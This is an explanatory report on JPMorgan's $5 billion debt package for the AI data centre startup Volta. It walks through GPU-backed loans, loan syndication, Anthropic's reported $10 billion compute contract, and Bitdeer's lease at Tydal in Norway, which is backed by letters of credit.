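# JPMorgan's $5 billion debt package for the AI data centre company Volta

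## What the deal is and how AI data centres are financed with debt

In August 2026 the American bank JPMorgan began asking lenders whether they would join a $5 billion debt package for Volta Infra Holdings, a company founded that year to rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. Volta wanted the money to build AI data centres, starting with a campus at Tydal in Norway that it leases from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. When The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (2026) appeared on 27 August, there was no loan yet, and neither company would comment. The terms came out in mid-October, when *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) described high interest rates and a provision on credit ratings.

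Volta is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money. These chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), carry out the huge number of simultaneous calculations that AI models need, and they are the main reason neoclouds borrow so much. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, gives a cost of $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell of an AI data centre and $21 million to $31 million once GPUs and servers are installed, which means the computers cost more than the building.

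### Who pays whom

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reportedly agreed to pay Volta $10 billion over six years for computing. Volta rents a building with power and cooling from Bitdeer and buys the GPUs from Nvidia. Since Volta must buy the GPUs before it can earn anything from them, lenders would provide the money, and Anthropic's payments would then cover the interest and repay the debt.

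Anthropic and Bitdeer have no direct contract with each other. Volta's computing contract with Anthropic and its lease with Bitdeer are separate agreements of different lengths, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*. If Anthropic stopped paying, Volta would still owe rent and interest. If Bitdeer finished the building late, Volta could have chips and debt but nothing to sell. Bitdeer (2026) refers to the customer only as "a leading AI lab", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

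Nvidia both owns a stake in Volta and sells it chips. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* (2026), critics call such arrangements circular because suppliers help to fund their own customers, which could magnify losses if demand for AI disappoints. The concern is weaker here than the word "circular" suggests, because Nvidia was one of several investors in a $300 million funding round, while the chips for Tydal cost billions and most of the money at risk would be the lenders'.

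### Borrowing against one project

A company can borrow on the strength of its whole business or of a single project. J.P. Morgan's guide to AI infrastructure finance calls these corporate debt and project-level debt. Corporate debt is quick and flexible. The borrower can spend the money on buildings, power or chips, and repayment does not depend on how any one of them performs. With project-level debt, lenders look mainly at the cash that one asset will bring in, usually under a long contract, and size the loan accordingly. The borrower gives up flexibility and accepts a more complicated structure, while the lenders get tighter protections.

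Two of JPMorgan's deals from 2026 illustrate the difference. In April it helped CoreWeave, the best-known American neocloud, raise $5.25 billion in its own name, partly through notes that investors can convert into shares. In June it led a $4.25 billion sale of notes for a single data centre in Texas owned by the company Hut 8. A tenant with an investment-grade credit rating, which means rating agencies think it unlikely to default, had already signed a 15-year lease on the whole site. Because of that lease, investors lent 95% of the project's cost.

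Volta could hardly have followed CoreWeave's example, because in August it was seven months old and had no record of earnings for a lender to study. Raghuram and Xu (2026), in *Investing in Volta*, explain that investors fund most startups about 18 months at a time, whereas securing land, power and GPUs takes five-year commitments. Lenders to data centres therefore want to see a long contract with a creditworthy customer. Raghuram and Xu write for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Volta, so their praise for the company should be discounted, but Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers make the same point from the lenders' side. They say every data centre financing depends mainly on who pays the rent and how reliably.

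Developers usually put such a project into a company of its own, which holds the contracts and little else. Lenders can then take control of the project if it fails, without untangling it from the parent's other business. Volta has done this with its lease, whose tenant is the subsidiary Volta Tydal AS, according to w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026). However, *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the debt as financing for the parent company, though the money is for Tydal. In economic terms it is project debt either way, since Volta has no other large source of income. It is uncertain what lenders would gain from a claim on the parent.

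Meta can borrow cheaply in its own name, but it still used a separate project company for its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of this joint venture, which issued the debt and leases the building to Meta. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) explains that Meta therefore didn't have to put the full debt on its own balance sheet, while the rating agency S&P still gave the bonds an A+ because Meta backed them. Large technology companies in these ventures also tend to take on the risk of delays and cost overruns, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*.

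Cleary Gottlieb advises investors who deal with neoclouds with weak credit to seek a guarantee from the parent or a backstop from a large cloud company, so that a stronger company must pay if the borrower or customer cannot. Failing that, it says, they should ask what another tenant would pay for the building. Volta's lenders would have no stronger company to turn to. Raghuram and Xu present it as an achievement that Volta arranged Tydal without a backstop from Nvidia or any of the big cloud companies, but the lack of one also gives lenders a reason to ask for more interest.

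### A short history of GPU-backed loans

A GPU-backed loan pays for AI chips, and the lenders take the chips and the customer contract they serve as security. The practice is a few years old and developed largely around CoreWeave. In 2024 the investment firms Blackstone, Magnetar and Coatue led a $7.5 billion loan to the company, which brought its total borrowing since its founding to $9.8 billion, according to *The new multi billion dollar debt deal for GPUs*. In March 2026 CoreWeave raised up to $8.5 billion more, in what it called the first investment-grade debt backed by GPU clusters and customer contracts. The rating agency Moody's rated the debt A3, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026).

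That rating probably depended more on the customer than on the chips. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more. GPUs last about seven years on average, according to Cleary Gottlieb, though some in the industry think they last as little as three. A lender who seizes chips halfway through a loan may therefore find few buyers for them.

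### What a loan costs, on $100

Interest on a loan of this kind has a moving part and a fixed part. The moving part is SOFR, the US overnight interest rate to which floating-rate dollar loans are tied. The fixed part is the spread, which lenders quote in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose a company borrows $100 for four years at a spread of 500 basis points. If SOFR is 4%, the company pays 9%, or $9 a year. If SOFR falls to 3%, it pays $8 a year.

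Lenders may also insist on paying less than face value. If they provide $96 and the company owes $100, for example, the $4 difference is called the original issue discount. The company pays $9 a year in interest on the full $100, and the lenders receive the extra $4 at the end. Their yield to maturity, including both interest and discount, is about 10.3% a year.

Yield is a fairer figure than spread for comparing loans, because a loan with a modest spread may be sold at a deep discount. On a floating-rate loan, yield is partly a forecast, because nobody knows where SOFR will be in three years. It also depends on when the company repays. If the company repays the full $100 after one year, lenders earn their $4 sooner and their yearly return rises.

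About a quarter of Volta's package is a term loan C, and the rest is a GPU-backed loan. A term loan C provides the collateral for a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if its client does not. A landlord may demand such a letter from a young tenant, who then borrows cash and leaves it with the bank as collateral. The tenant cannot spend this cash but pays interest on it, less whatever the deposit earns. If the tenant stops paying rent, the landlord collects from the bank and the bank keeps the cash. The term loan's lenders therefore bear the risk instead of the bank, because they are left with a claim on a tenant that has already failed to pay its rent.

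### How banks sell a loan

Few lenders would want the whole of a $5 billion loan to a new company, so banks syndicate it. They arrange one loan and sell pieces of it to many lenders, who all agree to the same terms. If one lender fails to pay in its share, the others do not have to cover it, according to LMA's *Guide to Syndicated Loans & Leveraged Finance Transactions*.

The borrower first gives one or more banks a mandate to negotiate the terms and find lenders. The arranging bank then privately asks investors what return they would want. JPMorgan had reached this stage with Volta in August. The answers are useful, but investors are not entirely candid, because seeming reluctant may get them a better price.

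After these talks, the bank launches the loan with a spread and fee based on them that it thinks will attract enough money. Lenders study the documents, check the borrower themselves and say by a deadline how much of the loan they will take. For Volta's GPU loan, the deadline was 5 p.m. New York time on 14 October.

A loan's pricing can change after launch. Before 1998 it rarely did, according to PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer*, and a bank that misjudged the market could end up holding more of the loan than it wanted. After the Russian debt crisis that year, banks began writing "market flex" into their agreements, which let them raise the spread or lower the price when a loan sold badly. They later also used it to cut the borrower's costs when demand was strong.

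CoreWeave was affected in July 2026, when the spread on a $2.6 billion GPU-backed loan rose from 425–450 basis points to 550 while the loan was being marketed, as 李 recounts. The loan closed on 10 August, with JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG as arrangers and a separate CoreWeave subsidiary as the borrower, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Once a loan closes, the lenders must provide the money, though the borrower may draw it in stages, as CoreWeave does. One lender, usually an arranging bank, then administers the loan for the rest. The arrangers often keep a larger share than any other lender, according to Ropes & Gray's *What is a syndicated loan*.

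### Who loses if buyers stay away

If investors want only $70 of the $100 loan, what happens to the other $30 depends on what the arranging bank promised at the start.

If the bank underwrote the loan, it promised the borrower the full amount whether or not investors bought it, so the bank has to provide the $30 itself. It can either sell that part of the loan at a loss or keep it, which ties up its own funds in debt it had meant to pass on. Banks charge a fee for this risk, and PNC's *When Is a Syndicated Loan Right for Your Commercial Real Estate Business*, an American bank's guide for clients, says the fee rises with the risk. If the agreement includes market flex, the bank can also raise the spread to attract more buyers, so the company is sure to get the money but may pay more interest than it expected.

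Lending for data centres carries real risk for banks. JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to spread $38 billion of loans for data centres tied to the software company Oracle, and some banks reportedly offered their portions to other investors at a discount. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* attributes the trouble to single loans so large that banks were hitting their internal limits on exposure to one risk.

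If the bank agreed only to best efforts, it promised to try to sell the loan but does not have to cover the missing $30. According to MFA's *Syndicated Loans* (2024), a summary by a fund industry association, the loan may then not close at all, or the parties may change the interest rate and other terms until enough lenders join. The bank loses some fees and perhaps some reputation, and the company may lose the project.

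JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, which had joined the deal by October, underwrote the $1.3 billion of Volta's package that supports the lease and offered the $3.7 billion for GPUs on a best-efforts basis. If investors had turned down the GPU loan, Volta could have had security for its landlord but no money for the computers whose revenue was supposed to cover the rent.

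## Volta and its first customer, January to August 2026

Ricard Boada set up Volta in January 2026. It had £1 of share capital, according to company filings cited in *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026). Seven months later, its bankers were asking lenders for $5 billion. Boada, who was 33, had been a senior vice-president in the infrastructure group of Brookfield Asset Management, a Canadian investment firm. There he worked on AI infrastructure deals, including a $5 billion partnership with the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy.

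His co-founder, Sofia Gumuzio, also came from Brookfield. Raghuram and Xu credit the two with building the firm's AI infrastructure platform. They say Boada knows how to finance and develop data centres, and Gumuzio has the contacts for land and power. An apparent draft of Volta's website lists two more co-founders, Patrick McGregor and Tristan Helmich, but coverage of the launch names only Boada and Gumuzio.

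Volta has no track record, so the founders' record matters a lot. But it is an imperfect guide, because at Brookfield they had a large investor's money and reputation behind them.

### What Volta had in August

When Volta announced itself on 4 August, it had about 100 staff in London, Palo Alto and New York, a lease in Norway, one customer and cloud software. It had not yet opened a data centre of its own. According to StorageReview's *Volta Comes Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership*, the company did not disclose how many GPUs it would install at the Norwegian site, or on what schedule.

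The software came from Genesis Cloud, a European company that had rented out GPUs since 2018 and served more than 20,000 users. Raghuram and Xu write that Volta acquired the Genesis team, whereas StorageReview writes that Volta bought technology. It is unclear whether Volta also took over paying customers, which would have given lenders at least a small record of earnings to study.

The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* reports that Volta has secured 1 gigawatt of power for the near term, but StorageReview describes the same gigawatt as part of a "stated development pipeline", which could include sites where Volta has no firm right to power yet. Tydal's 133 megawatts are about an eighth of that gigawatt, and The Next Web mentions further sites planned in Texas and Wyoming. Volta declined to answer Young's questions about the status of its projects. Its first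 accounts may not appear until the end of September 2027, so for now the public must rely mostly on what Volta and its backers choose to announce.

### The investors

Volta raised $300 million in two rounds, at a valuation of $2.4 billion. If that valuation includes the new money and everyone paid the same price per share, these investors own about an eighth of the company. Verdict, a business news site, reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Altimeter Capital led the funding. StorageReview also lists Nvidia and the Spanish asset manager Azora among the leaders.

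Two of Volta's directors, Raghuram and Xu, come from Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. The firm also invests in many young AI companies, the customers Volta says it wants to serve. It had largely avoided neoclouds until then, but Raghuram told reporters that the record of Volta's founders in financing projects and securing power changed its mind.

Jamin Ball, a partner at the technology investor Altimeter, said of the industry his firm was buying into, "There's going to be so many dead bodies and so much consolidation eventually." A shareholder can accept that risk because one success may pay for several failures, but a lender has much less reason to accept it because it earns the same interest however well Volta does.

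Michael Dell invested through his family office, and Dell Technologies, which he founded, will supply the servers and support services for Norway. Nvidia will supply the chips for those servers and also provides DSX, a platform Volta plans to use to develop its sites. Volta (2026) describes itself as an "NVIDIA Cloud Partner".

Buying shares does not oblige these prominent investors to repay Volta's debts, so the most they can lose is what they put in. The $300 million is also small compared with the $3.7 billion Volta wanted to borrow for GPUs, and it has to pay for staff and other projects too.

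### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Suppose Nvidia invests $100 in a neocloud, which spends the $100 on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $100 of sales, paid for with its own money. An outsider who looks only at the sales would overestimate how much customers want the chips. If demand for AI then falls, Nvidia's sales and the value of its shares in the neocloud both fall.

The worry is mostly about the size of such deals across the industry. The Next Web puts Nvidia's investments in AI companies in 2026 at more than $40 billion, and says Nvidia has discussed backing hundreds of billions of dollars of chip purchases for OpenAI. Nvidia's share of Volta's $300 million is tiny by comparison.

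Nvidia has gone much further for CoreWeave, where it is both a shareholder and a supplier. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a contract that requires Nvidia to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. Nvidia defended the agreement as a guarantee that computing capacity will be available when needed. Nvidia executive Gavin McLaughlin made a similar case for Volta, speaking of "expanding access to dependable, scalable AI infrastructure". On this view, Nvidia's money helps companies that want chips but could not otherwise finance them.

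That defence holds if the final customer pays with money from outside the circle. Anthropic has large revenues of its own, but it also takes investment from its suppliers. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amazon has put up to $25 billion into Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, while AMD, Nvidia's chip rival, is investing $5 billion and deploying two gigawatts of GPUs for it. Volta is therefore more exposed to circular financing through its customer than through Nvidia's stake.

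Nvidia's investment is also weak evidence for a lender that Volta is sound. Nvidia profits when Volta buys its chips, so it could make money overall even if its shares in Volta became worthless. The same applies to Dell, to a lesser degree.

### Volta's business case

Boada argues that computing power should be "financed, developed, and commercialised with the principles and scale of infrastructure", comparing it to railways, electricity and fibre-optic cable. Investors accept modest returns on such assets because the income is steady and often contracted for years. If they saw data centres the same way, Volta could borrow more cheaply and pass some of the saving on to customers. UKTN's *Volta emerges from stealth with £7.4bn AI lab partnership* reports that the company regards access to affordable capital as one of the industry's biggest bottlenecks.

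The comparison with railways and power lines, which can earn money for decades, fits the data centre building better than the GPUs. The GPUs last only a few years, so Volta's lenders would have to get their money back much sooner.

Raghuram and Xu describe how Volta would help companies that cannot borrow cheaply themselves. An AI startup that wants its own data centre capacity usually needs a backstop from Nvidia or a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google). Raghuram and Xu write that Volta instead "assembles the credit support, project equity, and debt behind each deployment."

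Credit support, such as a letter of credit, reassures landlords and suppliers that they will be paid. Project equity is the money the owners put into a particular site, and it absorbs losses first. Debt covers the rest of the cost, and lenders must be repaid before the owners receive anything.

Volta's customers may no longer need a backstop, but they could still stop paying. At Tydal, the lenders would bear much of that risk. They would also provide the credit support, through the term loan C. Volta put the arrangement together but planned to borrow most of what it needed.

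Raghuram and Xu were also premature in writing on 4 August that Volta had already assembled the "infrastructure debt" for Norway, since JPMorgan was still approaching lenders later that month. Volta may have had other loans or promises from banks by then, but it had not yet secured the money for the GPUs.

Volta's first customer, Anthropic, also differs from the startups emphasised in its pitch. Raghuram and Xu call Volta "the neocloud for Little Tech", their term for startups that compete with the largest technology companies, though they also include leading AI labs among its intended customers. 金融界's *传Anthropic签署100亿美元算力大单 持续扩充AI基础设施* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic had raised $65 billion earlier in the year. Tydal's success might therefore not show that lenders will finance data centres for companies with 18 months of cash.

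### The $10 billion contract

Volta announced a $10 billion partnership with an unnamed "AI lab" to develop the Norwegian site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Bloomberg reported the same day, citing people familiar with the matter, that the lab was Anthropic and that the agreement would run for six years. According to 金融界, Boada declined to name the customer, and Anthropic and Bitdeer did not comment.

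Headlines, including Young's, soon named Anthropic as the customer without qualification. WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* noted that neither company had confirmed the customer's identity. WowTale also treats the six-year term as unconfirmed, while The Next Web attributes it to Volta. No later confirmation from Volta or Anthropic is known.

Bloomberg's report is nonetheless plausible. Anthropic has been buying computing from almost anyone who can supply it, including Google, Amazon, AMD and SpaceX, and few other AI labs could sign a contract of this size. Lenders would presumably learn the customer's name before committing any money, so the uncertainty mainly affects the public.

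Spread evenly over six years, the contract would bring Volta about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly $12.5 million per megawatt. Volta must use that to cover rent, electricity, staff and interest, and to repay the loan for the chips. The contract's total value is about 2.7 times the planned GPU loan, but without knowing Volta's other costs, it is hard to say how much would be left for lenders in a bad year. Six years is most of a GPU's estimated life, so Volta cannot expect to earn much from the chips afterwards, and the contract has to cover nearly all of their cost.

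Volta would depend on Anthropic much more than Anthropic would depend on Volta. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the S-1, the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Volta's contract is less than 2% of that amount, so losing Volta would barely affect Anthropic, whereas Volta has no other announced customer of comparable size.

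Anthropic's many commitments also affect whether it can keep paying. In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Global Data Center Hub (2026) found in the same filing that by the end of June Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Its own customers, however, can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this mismatch could squeeze Anthropic's profits if demand slows. Many suppliers are financing buildings and equipment based on Anthropic's promise to pay, and Volta's lenders would rely on the same promise, so a fall in demand for Claude would hurt them all at once.

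### What the public does not know about the contract

StorageReview notes that Volta did not disclose the terms of its Norwegian project. Three of those terms are very important to anyone lending against the contract.

It is not known whether Anthropic must pay for capacity it does not use. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, a customer that used only 60% of the computers would still owe the full $1.7 billion a year. If it paid only for what it used, Volta would receive about $1 billion a year but owe nearly the same rent and interest. Kahn describes Anthropic's computing commitments in general as binding, which makes some form of take-or-pay likely in this contract, but not certain.

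No one has published the conditions under which Anthropic could leave, either. If it could cancel after three years, the contract would guarantee roughly $5 billion rather than $10 billion. A right to cancel over late delivery would matter even sooner, because Volta's landlord, Bitdeer, is due to hand over the site in two phases through March 2027, according to The Decoder. If Bitdeer caused a delay, Volta could then lose Anthropic as a customer.

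Anthropic may or may not have agreed to pay something in advance. A prepayment of $1 billion, for example, could cut the amount Volta needed to borrow for GPUs from $3.7 billion to $2.7 billion. It would also give Anthropic a reason to stay, since it would already have paid for computing it had yet to receive. Without a prepayment, the lenders would have billions at risk before Anthropic had paid anything.

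### The separate $5 billion from Azora

On 4 August, Volta announced a $5 billion programme with Azora, separate from JPMorgan's debt package. Azora manages more than $20 billion of property and infrastructure and has also bought shares in Volta. Verdict and StorageReview both say the programme will support future data centres, whereas JPMorgan was raising debt for Tydal.

Volta calls the programme "non-dilutive", meaning it can raise the money without issuing new shares in the parent company. Investors would put money into individual projects and take a share of what those projects earn. Volta's existing shareholders would keep the same percentage of the parent company but give up part of the income from each project.

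Accounts differ on what kind of money it is. Raghuram and Xu say it is for project equity, with banks providing debt alongside. The Next Web describes a financing pool that Azora arranged from a mix of banks. Economía Digital's *El nuevo negocio de Azora con Nvidia* (2026) says Azora is moving beyond ordinary data centre investment by putting money directly into Nvidia GPUs. These descriptions could each be partly true if the programme combines equity and bank loans and pays for both chips and buildings.

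How much Volta could build depends on whether the $5 billion is all equity or already includes the debt. If it is all equity and covers a fifth of each project's cost, it could support $25 billion of projects. At Cleary Gottlieb's estimate of $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, that would pay for roughly 800 to 1,200 megawatts, or about the whole of Volta's pipeline. If the $5 billion already includes the debt, it would pay for only about 160 to 240 megawatts, or one or two more sites the size of Tydal.

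It is also unclear how firmly Azora has committed. Asset managers often announce a programme before they have raised all the money or chosen the projects, and neither Volta nor Azora has said how much money is available now. Tydal's lenders could not safely treat the programme as a reserve, because Volta had announced it for other sites.

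## The Norwegian lease and its bank guarantees, June to August 2026

Tydal, the Norwegian site for which Volta wanted the money, began as a bitcoin mine. It is in central Norway, about 80 kilometres from Trondheim. Baxtel's *BitDeer*, a data centre directory entry, dates the mine to 2022 and lists carbon-free power, a substation that Bitdeer built itself and immersion cooling, in which the machines sit in liquid. The Norwegian entrepreneurs Lars Naas and Haakon Bryhni founded Tydal Data Center AS, which runs the site. Bitdeer agreed to buy the company in April 2024, according to Data Center Map's *Tydal Data Center*. Bitdeer (2025) reported in October 2025 that it had finished connecting the site to power.

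Less than six months later, on 30 March 2026, Bitdeer (2026) announced that a Norwegian contractor, Data Center Installations, would convert the Tydal mine into an AI data centre, mainly for colocation. In colocation, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own computers.

Bitdeer had good reason to want a tenant. In the second quarter of 2026, its own mining brought in $168.4 million and cost $171 million, including depreciation. A miner's income depends on the price of bitcoin, and its largest running cost is electricity. *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line* points out that the Volta lease removes the risk from changes in either price.

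An AI tenant needs more reliable power than a bitcoin miner. A miner that loses power for an hour loses an hour's coins, but a company that rents AI computers will have paid for them to run all the time. Bitdeer therefore advertises Tydal's two grid connections as well as its local hydropower. The contractor is to follow Nvidia's reference design for Vera Rubin, the chips Volta plans to install. The site's owners hope to use the waste heat to grow food on the property next door.

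### How big the site is

Volta has leased 121 megawatts of IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers themselves. Cooling and other overheads at Tydal should add about 10%, so the four halls would draw roughly 133 megawatts in total.

In March, Bitdeer had announced 180 megawatts for the whole campus, including two more halls of 47 megawatts that Volta has not leased. In its later first-quarter results, Bitdeer (2026) listed Tydal at 50 megawatts plus 175, a total of 225. When an analyst asked about the 225 on a call on 10 August, Bitdeer (2026) replied that the full amount was 180 and did not explain the difference. Since Bitdeer published the larger number after the smaller one, they may measure different things, perhaps the mine's electricity supply and the capacity of the converted halls.

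The schedule has changed more than the size. In March, Bitdeer expected to finish all 180 megawatts by December 2026. By August, it aimed to deliver half of Volta's capacity on 31 December 2026 and the other half on 31 March 2027, with the campus's remaining 47 megawatts to follow in the second half of 2027. Little more than a third of the campus would be ready by the original date.

Bitdeer held back the 47 megawatts on purpose. Its managers told analysts that they might use the capacity for the company's own AI cloud or lease it to someone else, and that Volta was interested in expanding. Bitdeer also rents out GPUs, so it competes with its tenant to some extent, as one analyst remarked on the call. If the lease fails, Bitdeer could use Volta's halls for its own cloud too, although it would have to find the money for the chips.

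### From signature to disclosure

In May, Bitdeer described talks with a tenant as advanced (*BTDR Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). On 18 June, Bitdeer (2026) called colocation leases "THE top priority for management", and on 29 June it signed one for Tydal.

Bitdeer (2026) said on 29 June that the signed lease would take effect only if certain conditions outside Bitdeer's control were met, including the tenant's arrangements with customers and suppliers. It warned that these conditions might never be met, and it did not disclose the tenant or the rent. Volta needed a building before it could promise computing to a customer, but could not safely commit to years of rent without one. The conditional lease let it negotiate for a building and a customer at the same time.

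Investors disliked the lack of detail. Bitdeer's shares fell about 7% that day, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026).

On 4 August, Bitdeer (2026) named Volta and published the main terms of the lease. Bitdeer had promised to do this once the lease took effect, so Volta had presumably met the conditions from June, though Bitdeer did not say so outright. Bitdeer's shares rose 23% before the market opened and were up 8% later that morning.

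### What Volta pays

The lease runs for 16 years and is worth about $4.7 billion in rent and service fees, both of which rise by 3% a year. Volta can extend it once, by eight years, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. It can also leave after year 10 without paying a fee.

Bitdeer gives the average price as $202 per kilowatt per month. For 121,000 kilowatts over 192 months, that does come to $4.7 billion. But because the rent rises every year, Volta would pay much less than the average at the start. If the whole site had opened on one day and the rent had risen by exactly 3% each year, rent in the first year would be about $233 million, or $161 per kilowatt per month, rising to $363 million in the sixteenth.

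The table divides the lease at the points where Volta's position changes. The amounts are calculated from the published total and the 3% increase, because neither company has released a payment schedule.

| Years of the lease | Yearly rent, first to last | Total | Volta's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | $233 million to $270 million | $1.5 billion | Anthropic's reported contract provides income |
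| 7–10 | $278 million to $304 million | $1.2 billion | Volta owes rent but has no announced customer |
| 11–16 | $313 million to $363 million | $2.0 billion | Volta may already have left without a fee |
| 17–24 | $374 million to $460 million | $3.3 billion | Volta pays only if it extends the lease |

The four totals add up to $8 billion, which matches Bitdeer's figure for the lease with its extension and suggests that the 3% increases continue to the end. The real payments will differ slightly because the site opens in two stages. If rent for each stage starts when that stage opens, Volta would owe about $10 million a month from January 2027 and $19 million a month from April.

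Volta also pays for electricity, at cost. If the halls drew their full 133 megawatts all year, they would use nearly 1.2 million megawatt-hours. Bitdeer paid an average of $44 per megawatt-hour across its sites in the second quarter of 2026, and at that price the bill would be about $51 million a year. If the price doubled, Volta, not Bitdeer, would bear the extra $51 million. Volta may be able to pass the increase on to Anthropic, but no one has published that part of their contract.

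Bitdeer pays the building's other running costs, property taxes and insurance out of the rent. It expects these to take about a tenth of the rent, leaving what it calls a net operating income margin of 90%. That margin makes the deal look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out head-office costs, depreciation and, as The Energy Mag notes, the cost of financing.

Six years of rent would take about 15% of Anthropic's reported $10 billion, and six years of electricity perhaps another 3%. Most of the rest would have to go towards the chips and interest on the money borrowed to buy them.

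This comparison assumes that Anthropic's whole $10 billion is for Tydal. Bitdeer says all 121 IT megawatts will serve the AI lab, but the lab's contract could also cover computers elsewhere. The Energy Mag says the companies have not disclosed how much of the contract Tydal will fulfil. If a fifth of the $10 billion were for another site, Tydal would bring in $8 billion and the rent would stay the same.

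### Six years of income and ten of rent

Volta can end the lease after ten years, so it has committed to only the first ten years of rent, or about $2.7 billion. That is a little over half of the $4.7 billion in Bitdeer's headline and about a third of the $8 billion. The Block reports that Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark Equity Research, also arrived at $2.7 billion.

Volta holds the options to leave and to extend. If market rents for data centres have fallen by year 10, Volta can leave or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower rent. If they have risen, it can stay and keep paying the old rent plus 3% a year, for up to 24 years in all. Bitdeer is therefore most likely to collect the full $8 billion if market rents rise and it could have charged another tenant more.

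Volta is exposed before year 10, however, because Anthropic's contract reportedly lasts six years and Volta would still owe about $1.2 billion for the four years after that. The Energy Mag notes that the companies have not said what customer arrangements, if any, support the later years.

Volta could fill the gap if Anthropic renewed or another customer took its place. By then the first chips would be near the end of their working life, so Volta would probably have to rent them out cheaply or borrow again to replace them. It might also find another company to take over the halls, if the lease allows it. Powered buildings should keep their value better than chips, and Tydal would still have its hydropower and grid connections.

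Volta risks having to look for a customer when customers are scarce. Suppose that in year 7 other data centres were charging $150 per kilowatt per month. Volta would be paying Bitdeer about $192. It would lose about $60 million that year if it could sublet all the halls at the market price, and the full $278 million if it could find nobody.

Volta could prepare by setting aside the $1.2 billion, about 12% of what Anthropic would reportedly pay over six years. But the lenders who financed the chips would want that money to repay their loan first, and shareholders would want some of it for new sites. A lender might not care much about the gap if Volta repaid the whole loan within six years. If the loan ran late, or Volta counted on refinancing part of it, the unpaid rent would affect the lender too.

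### What the letters of credit protect

Bitdeer would depend for ten years on a tenant with no track record, so it asked for letters of credit totalling about $1.3 billion. Affiliates of JPMorgan and "another top-tier global financial institution" were to arrange them, subject to customary conditions.

Palmer calculated that this was about 28% of the 16-year rent, or roughly four and a half years' rent at the average rate. Because the rent starts low, the sum would cover slightly more than the first five years.

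The $1.3 billion would also cover the four years after Anthropic's contract ends, which cost about $1.2 billion. The two amounts are close enough to suggest that the banks and Bitdeer had those years in mind, but no source says so. The $1.3 billion is also close to half of the ten-year commitment and to the first five years' rent, and a landlord could reasonably have asked for either.

If Volta stopped paying after two years, it would have about $2.2 billion of committed rent left, and the letters would cover a little under 60% of that. Bitdeer might still lose nothing if it found another tenant. If Volta stopped paying after six years and the letters still stood at $1.3 billion, they would cover everything it owed up to year 10.

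Neither Bitdeer nor Volta has published the conditions of the letters of credit, so it is not known whether they would still stand at that amount. Letters of credit often shrink over time or need regular renewal. It is also not known whether Bitdeer could draw the whole amount as soon as Volta defaulted, which a landlord would much prefer, or only claim each missed payment as it fell due.

The letters protect only Bitdeer. They would not repay the lenders who financed the chips or provide Anthropic's computing. The cash backing the letters was to come from term loan C, whose investors would bear the risk of unpaid rent.

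On the August call, an analyst from Needham, an investment bank, asked why Bitdeer had not obtained a guarantee from a chip maker or a large cloud company, as landlords in similar deals had. Bitdeer's managers declined to discuss the alternatives. They described the letters as the first such credit support from anyone other than a chip maker or large cloud company. They predicted that others would adopt the idea, because it opens new sources of funding and the banks have very high credit ratings.

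Landlords and exporters have long used letters of credit, but using them on this scale for an AI lease is new. For Bitdeer, a large bank's promise may well be as good as Nvidia's, but the two differ in who bears the risk. When Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's rent, it takes on the risk itself because it wants to sell chips. A bank with cash collateral takes on very little, so somebody else has to be willing to lose the cash. Whether the arrangement is widely adopted therefore depends more on investors than on landlords, who have every reason to like it.

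On 4 August, Bitdeer named JPMorgan as an arranger of the letters and as Volta's financial adviser on the lease. The Next Web reported JPMorgan's approach to lenders more than three weeks later, on 27 August. JPMorgan therefore knew the lease well when it began to offer the debt, but it had also advised the company whose debt it was selling, so an outside lender would have wanted to check the lease for itself. Bitdeer did not name the second institution, but it may have been Goldman Sachs, which had joined the debt deal by October.

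### Bitdeer's right to end the lease

In August the letters of credit did not yet exist. Bitdeer wrote that it "anticipated" them, and it could terminate the agreement if Volta missed certain milestones in arranging them. Bitdeer did not publish the milestones or their dates.

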